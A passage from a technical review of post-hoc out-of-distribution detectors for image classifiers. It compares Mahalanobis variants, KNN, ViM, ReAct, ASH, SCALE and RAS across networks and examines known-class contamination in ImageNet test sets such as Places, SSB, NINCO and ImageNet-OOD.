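Müller and Hein compared the two versions, with and without feature scaling, on 44 ImageNet classifiers, using the five unknown sets from OpenOOD v1.5. Scaling lowered average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% and helped on 41 of the networks. Two of the exceptions were augreg transformers, whose feature lengths were already well behaved. The third was a ResNet-50, on which FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%.

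On ResNet-50, FPR95 improved from 75.5% to 65.4% on the near sets but worsened from 32.2% to 43.0% on the far ones, which the average does not show. Length may have helped to identify the far images on this network. If so, scaling removed a useful cue along with the harmful one.

The fault also affects detectors on CIFAR-100. Müller and Hein describe the gains from scaling as smaller there, but across the eight CIFAR-100 networks in their main comparison, scaling lowered average FPR95 by 8.4 points, compared with 7.6 points on ImageNet.

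### KNN and ViM

Feature length can't explain KNN's fall, because KNN already scales every vector to length one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) defines the method as follows. Let $\hat\phi_{(k)}$ be the scaled feature vector of the training image that is the $k$-th closest to the new image. The score is

$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = -\lVert\hat\phi(x) - \hat\phi_{(k)}\rVert$$

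If the three nearest training images are at distances of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the score with $k=3$ is −0.5. Choosing $k$ above one prevents a single stray training image from making an unknown image look familiar. The method doesn't assume that the classes have a particular shape.

In OpenOOD v1.5, KNN beats MSP on CIFAR-10's near sets but does worse than MSP on ImageNet-1K's near sets. It still beats MSP on ImageNet-1K's far sets. Its distances remain useful for detecting plants and textures, but are much less useful for detecting unknown classes that resemble the known ones.

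One likely reason is that KNN gives every direction in feature space equal weight. It doesn't use a covariance matrix to rescale differences, and Ren and colleagues' analysis suggests that many directions carry features common to known and unknown images. ImageNet's thousand classes also include many more known animals that an unfamiliar animal could be close to.

ViM, from Wang and colleagues, combines a distance with the classifier's output. It finds the main directions in which the training features vary, and splits each new feature vector into a part along those directions and a remainder, $r(x)$. A long remainder means that the image has features unlike those of the training data. ViM turns its length into an additional, "virtual" logit and calculates the softmax probability of this extra class:

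$$v(x) = \alpha\,\lVert r(x)\rVert \qquad\qquad p_{\text{virtual}}(x) = \frac{\exp(v(x))}{\exp(v(x)) + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp(f_i(x))}$$

The constant $\alpha$ scales the virtual logit to match the average size of the largest real logit on training images. The detector rejects an image when $p_{\text{virtual}}$ is high. With real logits of 5, 2 and 1, a virtual logit of 2 gives a $p_{\text{virtual}}$ of 0.04, and a virtual logit of 6 gives 0.72. The MSP would be 0.94 in both cases because it uses only the real logits.

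ViM has a weakness similar to KNN's. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-1K, its far-OOD score hardly changes, but its near-OOD score drops by almost 17 points. A remainder outside the usual directions is good evidence that an image is strange, but an unknown dog breed may have features that fit those directions well.

### Is distance itself at fault?

Müller and Hein's 44 networks provide a broader test than the single ResNet-50 used for OpenOOD's main ImageNet results. The table gives average FPR95 in per cent, and lower is better. The far-OOD column is calculated from their other two averages.

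| Detector | All five sets | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.7 | 65.6 | 44.1 |
| KNN | 48.9 | 69.5 | 35.2 |
| ViM | 41.9 | 62.7 | 28.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5 | 62.5 | 29.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8 | 58.8 | 30.5 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9 | 52.9 | 22.9 |

Even the original Mahalanobis score beats the MSP on average and on 41 of the 44 individual networks. Its poor reputation on ImageNet is therefore due in large part to the networks researchers happened to use. Many of these 44 were pretrained on larger collections that contain some of the "unknown" classes, which complicates comparisons between networks. But the score also beats the MSP on most of the networks without such pretraining.

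Training matters more here than network design. Mahalanobis has an FPR95 of 49.5% on the ResNet-50 above, but 95.5% on another ResNet-50 trained to place images of the same class close together. Scaling lowers the 95.5% to 44.5%. Müller and Hein also tested two transformers with the same design and pretrained weights that differed only in how they were fine-tuned. Mahalanobis had an FPR95 of 25.7% on one and 54.2% on the other.

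According to these results, most of the Mahalanobis failure comes from the original formula and the features of particular networks. KNN has a broader problem, because it does worse than the MSP on the near sets even when averaged over 44 networks. Yet Mahalanobis++, which also measures distances between vectors of length one, has a near-OOD FPR95 almost 17 points lower than KNN's. Unlike KNN, it compares images with class means and adjusts for the spread in each direction. Distance can therefore work for similar classes if it accounts for how the features of the known classes vary.

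Before testing on any unknown images, a user can also compare the spread of the training features' lengths with the spread the fitted Gaussians predict, as Müller and Hein did. A large mismatch is a reason not to use the original score. The check doesn't guarantee that scaling will help on every test set, as the far-OOD results for ResNet-50 show.

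## Why do detectors that alter activations do better on ImageNet?

ReAct and ASH are the two best post-hoc detectors on OpenOOD v1.5's ImageNet-1K test with ResNet-50, but both score below the MSP on CIFAR-10. Both change an image's activations, the individual numbers in its feature vector, before the last layer turns them into logits. In experiments, these changes help on ResNet-50 and similar networks, but on several newer ImageNet networks ASH does worse than random guessing. Nobody has yet shown why the changes help less on CIFAR-10.

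### The energy score

After changing the activations, both methods usually compute the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. For logits of 5, 2 and 1, the energy score is 5.07, slightly more than the largest logit, and the MSP is 0.94. Adding 3 to every logit raises the energy score to 8.07 but leaves the MSP unchanged, because the MSP depends only on the differences between logits. The energy score therefore reflects the overall size of the logits, which depends directly on the activations. Some papers negate the energy score and treat low values as a sign of a known image, which gives the same ranking.

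### Capping large activations

*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) compared the last hidden layer's activations for known and unknown images, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For known images, the average activation was nearly the same in every unit of the layer. For the plants in iNaturalist, it varied far more between units, and some units had very high averages. Scenes and textures produced a similar pattern. Such high activations can raise a logit, and with it the classifier's confidence, on an image that belongs to none of the classes it was trained on.

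ReAct limits them as follows:

1. Run known images through the network and collect their activations in the last hidden layer.
2. Choose a cap $c$ that is higher than 90% of these activations. For ResNet-50, this gave $c = 1.0$.
3. For a new image, lower every activation above $c$ to $c$.
4. Compute the logits from the capped activations, then the energy score.

Suppose a network has four activations and two classes. Class A's logit is three times the sum of the first two activations, and class B's logit is three times the sum of the last two.

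| Image | Activations | Energy score | Activations capped at 1.0 | Energy score after capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 | 6.30 | 1.0, 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 | 5.71 |
| Unknown | 0.1, 0.2, 3.0, 0.1 | 9.30 | 0.1, 0.2, 1.0, 0.1 | 3.39 |

Before capping, the unknown image has the higher score because of a single activation of 3.0. Capping removes most of that activation but hardly changes the known image's score, so the known image now scores higher, as it should.

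On Huang and Li's four test sets, ReAct lowered the energy score's average FPR95 from 58.4% to 31.4% when it capped activations at the 90th percentile. A cap at the 99th percentile gave 44.6%, and one at the 65th gave 74.6%, which is worse than no cap. The 90th-percentile cap also lowered classification accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%, but a user can avoid this by classifying accepted images with their original activations.

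Sun and colleagues also showed mathematically that a cap removes more, on average, from activations that vary more or have a longer upper tail. If activations follow a bell curve centred on 0.5 and the cap is 1, doubling the standard deviation from 0.5 to 1 raises the average amount removed from 0.04 to 0.20. This explains why capping works when activations are irregular, but not why unknown images produce irregular activations.

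### Where the large activations come from

Sun and colleagues suggested that batch normalization is responsible. This common network component shifts and rescales each unit's values:

$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z - m}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $m$ and $v$ are the unit's mean and variance over the training images, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned constants, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The unit may have a different mean and variance over unknown images, and the formula can then give it unusually high values.

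To test this, they recomputed $m$ and $v$ from a batch of unknown images. Their activations became about as regular as those of known images, and the energy score's AUROC on iNaturalist rose from 89.95% to 99.59%, compared with 96.22% for ReAct. These statistics therefore strongly affect the activations. But the experiment requires knowing beforehand which images are unknown, and treating them differently from known images may itself make the two easier to separate.

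Networks with two other kinds of normalization also produced irregular activations, so batch normalization can't be the only cause. ReAct lowered average FPR95 by 23.5 points on one of these networks and by 14.7 on the other. Batch normalization alone can't explain the difference between datasets either, because the standard ResNet-18 that Sun and colleagues used for CIFAR has it too.

### Removing small activations and rescaling the rest

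ASH, which Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, takes nearly the opposite approach. Its main version, ASH-S, works on one image at a time:

1. Add up all the image's activations to get $Q$.
2. Set the smallest $p$ per cent of them to zero.
3. Add up the remaining activations to get $Q_p$.
4. Multiply the remaining activations by $\exp(Q/Q_p)$.
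5. Compute the logits and the energy score.

ASH-P only removes the small activations. ASH-B also sets each remaining activation to $Q$ divided by the number that remain. Unlike ReAct, ASH doesn't need training images, because its threshold comes from the input image itself.

The ratio $Q/Q_p$ is larger when an image's activations are spread over many units than when a few units dominate. In the earlier example, if ASH-S removes half the activations, the ratio is 2.4/2.1 for the known image and 3.4/3.2 for the unknown one, so ASH-S multiplies the remaining activations by 3.14 and 2.89 respectively. This favours the known image, but not by enough to reverse the ranking, because ASH-S keeps the very large activation that ReAct would cap.

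On the same ResNet-50 test, ASH-S had an average FPR95 of 22.8%, almost nine points lower than ReAct's. Djurisic and colleagues conjectured that large networks produce redundant features and that removing some of them cleans up the representation. They left testing this conjecture to future work.

### Does the pruning or the rescaling do the work?

In *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested ASH's two steps separately on ImageNet. Pruning alone lowered AUROC steadily as they removed more activations. Rescaling alone raised it until the threshold reached about the 85th percentile. ASH, which does both, scored between the two. They therefore dropped the pruning and multiplied all the activations by the same factor, and called this method SCALE.

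Their explanation starts from the mean and standard deviation of the activations. They model activations as bell curves with negative values set to zero, and assume that

$$\frac{\mu_{\text{known}}}{\sigma_{\text{known}}} > \frac{\mu_{\text{unknown}}}{\sigma_{\text{unknown}}}$$

They prove that under this condition, over some range of percentiles, the largest activations make up a smaller share of the total in known images than in unknown ones. Pruning therefore removes a larger share of the total from known images, while rescaling raises their activations more. In the example above, pruning removes 12.5% of the known image's total and only 5.9% of the unknown one's.

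Hassan and colleagues reran both methods on four ImageNet networks, and SCALE's average FPR95 was one to four points lower than ASH's on each. This supports the claim that most of ASH's gain comes from rescaling, since SCALE does at least as well without pruning.

The claim that pruning hurts is less certain. In Djurisic and colleagues' own ResNet-50 test, ASH-P removed 60% of the activations without rescaling the rest, and lowered the energy score's FPR95 from 58.4% to 50.3%. When they removed 65% and replaced the rest with random numbers between 0 and 10, FPR95 was 45.4%. This version didn't use the ratio $Q/Q_p$, so knowing which units respond most strongly must also be useful.

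Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that Xu and colleagues' condition failed on three of OpenOOD's four main benchmarks. Yet in their results SCALE beat both ASH-P and the plain energy score on three of the four, including at least two where the condition failed. The proof may be correct for activations that meet its assumptions, but it can't fully explain why rescaling works.

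### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet side by side

ReAct and ASH build on the energy score, so comparing them with the energy score alone shows the effect of changing the activations. The figures are from Zhang and colleagues and give AUROC in per cent as near-OOD/far-OOD.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18) | ImageNet-1K (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 87.58 / 91.21 | 75.89 / 89.47 |
| ReAct | 87.11 / 90.42 | 77.38 / 93.67 |
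| ASH | 75.27 / 78.49 | 78.17 / 95.74 |
| GradNorm | 54.90 / 57.55 | 72.96 / 90.25 |

GradNorm, from *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021), scores an image by the size of a loss's gradient with respect to the last layer's weights. The loss is lowest when all classes have equal probability. The gradient's size equals the sum of the activations' absolute values times the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities and equal probability, so images with large activations and confident predictions score high.

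Changing the activations lowers ASH's score by about 12 points on CIFAR-10 but raises it by two to six on ImageNet-1K. ReAct hardly changes the CIFAR-10 scores. Even after its rise, GradNorm beats the energy score on ImageNet-1K by less than a point on the far sets and trails it by three on the near ones.

The version of ASH also matters. The "ASH" in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark seems to be ASH-B, because its averages over all test sets are within 0.1 points of Guglielmo and Masana's ASH-B results on CIFAR-10, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K. On CIFAR-10, Guglielmo and Masana got an average AUROC of 77.5% for ASH-B, 82.9% for ASH-S and 90.0% for the energy score, so using ASH-S would close less than half of the gap between ASH-B and the energy score.

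Results on CIFAR are more favourable in the papers that introduced the two methods. These are average FPR95 figures, in per cent, before and after changing the activations.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (ResNet-18 for CIFAR, ResNet-50 for ImageNet) | 35.6 → 32.9 | 71.9 → 59.6 | 58.4 → 31.4 |
| ASH-S (DenseNet-101 for CIFAR, ResNet-50 for ImageNet) | 26.6 → 15.1 | 68.5 → 41.4 | 58.4 → 22.8 |

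Both methods helped on all three datasets, but least on CIFAR-10, where the energy score already did well. Their larger gains on CIFAR-100 are further evidence that image size isn't the main cause of the difference.

The CIFAR tests behind these figures include the resized LSUN images and other easy unknown sets. Easy test sets can't be the whole explanation, because Djurisic and colleagues also found that ASH-S beat the energy score at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, which is one of the near-OOD sets on which ASH does badly in OpenOOD v1.5. The two studies used different versions of ASH and different networks, and either difference could be responsible.

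ASH can work on CIFAR-10 without a change of network design. Hassan and colleagues used the same design as Zhang and colleagues, a ResNet-18, and found that ASH lowered FPR95 from 35.5% to 21.0% on the six older test sets. Differences in training, test images or the version of ASH could explain their result.

### How much to prune

The best pruning percentage also differs between datasets. Djurisic and colleagues used the following percentages, with DenseNet-101 for CIFAR and ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

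| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASH-P | 90 | 80 | 60 |
| ASH-B | 95 | 85 | 65 |
| ASH-S | 95 | 90 | 90 |

DenseNet-101 has 342 activations in the layer that ASH alters, and ResNet-50 has 2,048. ASH-B therefore keeps about 17 of DenseNet-101's activations on CIFAR-10 and about 717 of ResNet-50's on ImageNet. The network changes along with the dataset, so these settings don't show which of the two determines the best percentage of activations to keep.

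Results from other ImageNet networks suggest that the improvement depends heavily on the network. With 65% pruning, ASH-B lowered FPR95 from 54.3% to 32.2% on VGG-16, an older convolutional network. On DenseNet-121, 65% pruning lowered it only from 50.4% to 47.1%, but 90% pruning lowered it to 30.4%. ASH-S with 90% pruning worked well on DenseNet-121 but barely beat the energy score on VGG-16.

A user who copies a setting from another network may lose most of the benefit. A copied setting probably doesn't explain ASH's poor CIFAR-10 result in OpenOOD v1.5, though, because the benchmark's software searches for good settings on separate validation images.

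Results also depend on which unknown images are used, even when the network and settings stay the same. On ResNet-50, ReAct's FPR95 is 20.4% on iNaturalist but 47.3% on Textures, where ASH-S reaches 11.9%. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports a similar weakness on Textures for its own way of altering activations. Combining this method with a distance-based score gave an FPR95 almost five points lower than SCALE's.

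### Beyond ResNet-50

ReAct, ASH and SCALE also work on convolutional networks other than ResNet-50. In Hassan and colleagues' ImageNet tests on ResNet-34, ResNet-50, MobileNet-v2 and DenseNet-121, all three beat the energy score on every network, and ASH lowered FPR95 by 20 to 35 points.

All four networks set negative values to zero before the last layer, a step called rectification, but many newer networks don't. Guglielmo and Masana list ten of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers, and only two of them always pass non-negative values to the last layer.

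The table shows the detectors' average AUROC, in per cent, over the five ImageNet test sets in OpenOOD v1.5. EfficientNet and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer. Only ResNet-50 applies a ReLU to its last activations.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 84.03 | 76.76 | 69.36 | 59.36 | 72.35 |
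| ReAct | 87.15 | 84.27 | 77.87 | 80.85 | 79.12 |
| ASH-P | 85.44 | 63.24 | 31.68 | 16.89 | 22.32 |
| ASH-S | 89.68 | 56.18 | 32.59 | 26.86 | 22.68 |
| SCALE | 90.42 | 59.05 | 60.10 | 65.22 | 68.64 |

ASH-S does almost as well as SCALE on ResNet-50, but on ConvNeXt and ViT it ranks most pairs of known and unknown images in the wrong order. The two ConvNeXt columns show that the problem isn't limited to transformers.

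ReAct beats the energy score on all five networks, and by more on the four newer ones than on ResNet-50. ReAct's absolute score does get much worse on transformers, as Zhang and colleagues report, but in Guglielmo and Masana's results the energy score falls even further from ResNet-50 to ViT, so capping activations is still useful there.

Negative activations explain part of the failure of rescaling, because they can make the multiplier depend on how positive and negative activations cancel. Suppose an image has activations of 3, 1, −1 and −2, and the method keeps the top half when it computes $Q_p$. Then $Q = 1$ and $Q_p = 4$, so the ratio is 0.25. If the −1 were −3 instead, $Q$ would be −1 and the ratio −0.25, and rescaling would shrink the activations to 78% of their size. With rectified activations, the ratio cannot fall below 1.

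This can't explain why ASH-P fails, because ASH-P doesn't use the ratio. ASH-P may fail because setting negative activations to zero removes evidence that would have lowered some logits. Comparing otherwise similar networks with and without rectification would test this directly, but the networks in the table also differ in design and training.

Other studies found that methods which alter activations or weights don't carry over well to new network designs. *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) tested DICE, which removes weights from the last layer, on an ImageNet network without convolutions or attention. DICE had an average FPR95 of 89.7%, compared with 74.0% for the energy score. *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic, 2024), which has the same first author as the ASH paper, states that neither ASH nor SCALE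 had been successful across a diverse set of networks.

Guglielmo and Masana's own method, RAS, uses neither the pruning percentage nor the ratio. It sorts the activations of each known image by size and averages these sorted lists. For a new image, it replaces the largest activation with the average largest, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on. Every image then has the same set of activation values, and images differ only in which unit has which value.

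RAS scores 86.55% on ResNet-50, nearly four points below SCALE, but stays above 81% on the other four networks. On CIFAR-10, it scores 90.24%, compared with 90.00% for the energy score and 85.18% for SCALE. The RAS results suggest that much of the useful information is in which units respond most strongly. But SCALE's lead on ResNet-50 suggests that the sizes of the activations, which RAS discards, also help there.

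## Are the ImageNet test sets sound?

More than half of the "unknown" images in Places, one of Huang and Li's four test sets, show an ImageNet class. The benchmark penalizes a detector for accepting these images, as with the dogs in Tiny ImageNet. Test sets with few such images usually come from other collections and look unlike ImageNet's photographs, so a detector can score well by reacting to the style.

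### Known classes among the unknown images

To measure contamination, Bitterwolf and colleagues drew 400 random images from each popular test set and searched them by eye for objects from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, including objects in the background. They left out images they were unsure about, which made up at most 6.7% of a sample.

Their counts also show the best score a detector could reach. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the unknown images show known classes and score like any other known image, and that a perfect detector ranks every truly unknown image below every known one. At the usual threshold, it accepts 95% of the contaminated images and none of the others. For AUROC, a known image outscores a truly unknown one every time and a contaminated one half the time. This gives

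$$\mathrm{FPR95} = 0.95\,q \qquad\qquad \mathrm{AUROC} = (1-q) + \frac{q}{2} = 1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

With $q = 0.5$, a perfect detector has an FPR95 of 47.5% and an AUROC of 75%. The table applies the formulas to the shares that Bitterwolf and colleagues found, with all figures in percent.

| Test set | Images showing a known class | FPR95 of a perfect detector | AUROC of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
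| Places | 59.5 | 56.5 | 70.3 |
| Species | 57.0 | 54.2 | 71.5 |
| SSB-easy | 53.4 | 50.7 | 73.3 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 | 39.5 | 79.2 |
| Galil and colleagues' classes | 38.2 | 36.3 | 80.9 |
| Textures | 25.6 | 24.3 | 87.2 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 | 19.2 | 89.9 |
| Textures without four categories | 20.0 | 19.0 | 90.0 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 4.7 | 97.6 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 | 2.4 | 98.8 |

With samples of 400 images, the shares have a margin of error of up to five percentage points. The best possible scores are also approximate, because a known object in the background probably scores lower than one in the centre of the picture. A very good detector could therefore slightly exceed the maximum the formulas give.

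Some contamination comes from whole classes that overlap with ImageNet-1K. Huang and Li chose classes from Places that they believed were absent from ImageNet-1K, but the "hayfield" and "cornfield" pictures show ImageNet's "hay" and "corn", and the "underwater" pictures mostly show coral reefs and scuba divers. SSB includes rainbow lorikeets, although "lorikeet" is a known class. Such overlaps can't always be found using WordNet, which doesn't place "police dog" above or below any breed, even though most of the pictures in that class show German shepherds.

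Other images do belong to an unknown class but also show a known object. Some pictures of table knives include a plate, and the "striped" category of Textures has many zebras. Filtering by class name can't remove these images. Even in the classes that Galil and colleagues strictly filtered, more than a third of the sampled images showed a known class.

Contamination in SSB-hard matters most for current comparisons, because SSB-hard is one of the two near-OOD sets in OpenOOD v1.5. Zhang and colleagues use 980 of its 1,000 classes. Even if every image in the 20 excluded classes showed a known class, about 40% of the remaining images would still show one. A perfect detector would then score about 80% on SSB-hard and 100% on an uncontaminated second set, for an average of 90%. The near-OOD scores of MSP (76.0%) and ASH (78.2%) are therefore closer to the maximum than they look.

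Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, report significant contamination in SUN, which Bitterwolf and colleagues' survey did not cover, as well as in Places and both SSB splits. They say some contaminated images closely resemble ImageNet's training classes, and they excluded all four sets from their main results. They also mention a 20% overlap for OpenImage-O. This looks like a slip, because elsewhere they call the overlap insignificant, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found only 4.9%.

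### How contamination affects comparisons

If every detector treats the contaminated images exactly like other known images, contamination makes the differences between detectors look smaller but doesn't change their order:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = (1-q)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{clean}} + \frac{q}{2}$$

On Places, a true lead of ten points would be measured as four. Rabinowitz and colleagues may have seen this effect with their detector, COSTARR, which compares an image's features with the average for the predicted class, both before and after multiplying them by the last layer's weights. COSTARR significantly outperformed its closest rival, PostMax, in the main tests but not on the contaminated sets.

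Contamination can change the ranking of detectors when one recognizes the known objects more often than another. Suppose half of a test set is contaminated. Detector A accepts 95% of the contaminated images and 20% of the truly unknown ones, so its measured FPR95 is 57.5%. Detector B accepts only 50% of the contaminated images, because it misses many of the known objects, and 30% of the truly unknown ones, so its measured FPR95 is 40%. B appears much better, although A is better at both accepting known objects and rejecting unknown ones.

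In one real example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a vision transformer recognized a pole, an ImageNet class, in a picture of an empty desert road and accepted the image as in-distribution. A ResNet-50 made no confident prediction and rejected the image, which the benchmark counted as correct.

A second example, a photo of a flying fox with oranges in the background, is more debatable. The flying fox is an unknown animal, but the transformer recognized the oranges and accepted the image. Bitterwolf and colleagues count this as correct because they define an image as unknown only if it contains no known object. A user who wanted to know what the animal was would probably prefer a rejection. Removing such images from a test avoids the question, but detectors will still encounter them in use.

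They also measured FPR95 on their samples before and after removing images with known objects. With a vision transformer on Species, cleaning lowered the MSP's FPR95 by 25.6 points and the Mahalanobis detector's by 33.2. On Places, the drops were 19.6 and 26.3 points. Contamination had therefore made the Mahalanobis detector's advantage over the MSP look about seven points smaller on both datasets. For one strong detector on Species, more than 85% of the apparent false acceptances contained a known object.

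### NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a clean and difficult test set without looking at the images, because an automatic filter would have to be an excellent detector already. For NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", they did the checking themselves instead of hiring labellers:

1. Choose a class from an existing dataset or the web, and use WordNet, dictionaries and species information to make sure that it doesn't fall under any ImageNet class.
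2. Inspect every image in the class, with a vision transformer's five best guesses alongside as a reminder of the 1,000 known classes.
3. Delete the image if a known object is even partly visible, if there is any doubt, or if the unknown object itself is missing, as in photographs of animal tracks.

They interpreted the known classes broadly. ImageNet's "orangutan" class lists the scientific name of the Bornean species, but the everyday name also covers the Sumatran species, so they would not use Sumatran orangutans as unknowns. A northern elephant seal does count as unknown because it is not a sea lion.

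The finished set has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Thirty-seven classes come from iNaturalist, mostly through Species, and others show food, household objects or landscapes. The transformer's predictions may have introduced a small bias, because they make it easier to notice the known objects that this network recognizes. The deleted images may therefore include more of its apparent mistakes than of another network's.

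Some detectors and networks ranked differently on NINCO than on the older sets. With a pretrained vision transformer, ViM was the best detector on the older sets, but Mahalanobis was the best on NINCO, and relative Mahalanobis rose from sixth place to second. When Bitterwolf and colleagues compared networks using only the MSP, transformers pretrained with CLIP were best on the older sets and a ConvNeXt was best on NINCO. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of contamination, because NINCO also has different subjects. But Bitterwolf and colleagues report that the cleaned samples of the older sets lead to similar overall conclusions.

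The MSP is hard to beat on NINCO. The energy score had a lower FPR95 than the MSP on only one of the 12 networks trained on ImageNet-1K alone, and MaxLogit did on three. Relative Mahalanobis did better, beating the MSP on 11. ReAct's results depended heavily on the network. On a ResNet-50 with 80.4% classification accuracy, it accepted 97.4% of the unknown images, compared with 72.4% for the MSP. In OpenOOD v1.5, which uses a less accurate ResNet-50, ReAct beats the MSP on the near-OOD sets.

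These figures are averages over 64 classes that vary greatly in difficulty. The best detector in the study, Mahalanobis with a pretrained transformer, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals and 84% of donuts but no California pitcher plants. The network often misclassified the seals as sea lions and the donuts as bagels. The seals can usually be identified, since a transformer trained on ImageNet-21K labelled 92% of them as fur seals. A user who expects a particular kind of unknown image can learn more from the relevant classes than from the average. Most classes have 100 images or fewer, though, so small differences in the results for a single class mean little.

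### A new class or a new style?

Careful inspection can't remove the visual differences between ImageNet's photographs and those from iNaturalist or a food dataset. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) argue in *ImageNet-OOD* that even hand-checked sets such as NINCO and OpenImage-O may contain hidden covariate shifts, because the people who collected those images, and their methods, were different from ImageNet's. They therefore took their unknown classes from ImageNet-21K, whose photographs have the same origin as those of the known classes, and tried to remove the contamination by hand.

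They first removed the ImageNet-1K classes and everything above or below them in the WordNet tree. This excluded "frozen dessert", for example, because it includes ice cream. They also removed everything under "organism", where WordNet mixes biological and everyday categories. The class "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, but the tree doesn't connect it to ImageNet's cattle class.

This left 5,074 classes, far too many to compare with all 1,000 known ones. Yang and colleagues compared known classes only with their immediate neighbours in the tree, such as "microwave" with "food processor", which still meant checking 13,831 pairs. They rejected classes that people can't reliably tell apart from known ones in photographs. For example, a viola looks like a violin, and nearly every picture of an Aqualung shows a scuba diver wearing one.

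They then applied a stricter test of what counts as a new class. A classifier trained only on "dog" and "vehicle" may have learned only to tell animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is arguably an unusual member of a known class. They removed classes that were ambiguous in this way. Finally, they examined the 1,000 images most similar to ImageNet-1K's validation images and deleted those they could not tell apart from them. The resulting set, ImageNet-OOD, has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

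ImageNet-OOD contains no animals, so it can't test whether a detector flags an unfamiliar bird or dog breed. Some contamination may also remain, because its makers checked classes more thoroughly than individual images. For example, "volleyball net" is an unknown class, but some of its images may well show a volleyball, which is a known class.

The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, that Yang and colleagues measured, averaged over 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. Max-Cosine compares the direction of an image's feature vector with that of each class's weights.

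| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 |
| MaxLogit | 87.9 | 80.5 |
| Energy score | 87.6 | 79.9 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 |
| KNN | 76.0 | 59.3 |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beats the MSP by 5.5 points and ViM beats it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM ties with the MSP, ASH-B falls slightly behind, and no detector beats the MSP by as much as one point. Results on a single network vary a little more. On ResNet-50, ODIN with temperature scaling but no pixel shift beat the MSP by 1.2 points on ImageNet-OOD and by 3.4 on OpenImage-O.

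Removing covariate shift is one possible reason why the gains disappear, and the difficulty of ImageNet-OOD is another. Yang and colleagues chose its classes from the immediate neighbours of known ones, so its images are closer in meaning to the known classes than most of OpenImage-O's. Newer detectors may gain less on any difficult set, as several do on OpenOOD's near-OOD sets.

Yang and colleagues' other experiments give more direct evidence that detectors respond to style. They used ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 pictures of 200 known classes in the form of paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos and so on. Under the definition by class, a detector should accept all of these. Yang and colleagues divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each, according to how far an image was from its nearest ImageNet-1K image. They measured this distance with a network that had never trained on ImageNet,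 and fitted a line to each set's results:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{distance}$$

A higher $\alpha$ means a detector separates the set more easily from ordinary ImageNet photographs, after allowing for distance. For the energy score, the 95% confidence interval for $\alpha$ was 0.850 to 0.874 on the restyled known classes and 0.755 to 0.779 on the unknown ones. ViM and ReAct were also more sensitive to the new style than to the new classes. For the MSP, the two intervals overlapped.

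In another experiment, they ran seven detectors on ResNet-50 networks with random weights. These networks had learned nothing, so the detectors should have performed at chance, but they gave blurry ImageNet photographs low scores and noisy ones high scores. Part of their response must therefore come from simple image patterns that affect even an untrained network. On ImageNet-OOD, the detectors stayed close to chance, which suggests that these patterns don't help them identify its images as out-of-distribution.

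ViM tended to flag pictures that look like textures, while ASH-B tended to flag pictures containing text. OpenImage-O seems to have more pictures of both kinds than ImageNet-OOD, which could partly explain why these detectors do well on it.

A comparison with open-set recognition suggests that sensitivity to style doesn't fully explain success on out-of-distribution tests. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, tested methods from both fields on both kinds of task and found a strong correlation between the results. Open-set tests usually hold out classes from a single dataset. If the usual out-of-distribution tests rewarded only sensitivity to style, success on them should be a poor predictor of success on those held-out classes.

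This is compatible with the small gains on ImageNet-OOD, where six of the nine detectors score between 79.5% and 80.7% and the other three score below 65%. Detectors can differ enough overall to produce a strong correlation even if the best ones are almost equal.

Wang and colleagues also proposed a larger benchmark meant to separate the two tasks more clearly. Outlier Exposure, the best method on the standard benchmarks, performed poorly on it, while scores that depend on the length of the feature vector consistently showed promise. Length is less dependable in other work. PostMax divides the largest logit by the vector's length because unknown images had longer vectors in the networks its designers studied. Rabinowitz and colleagues, however, point to other studies that found the opposite, and to large differences between classes within one network.

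### Counting restyled images as known

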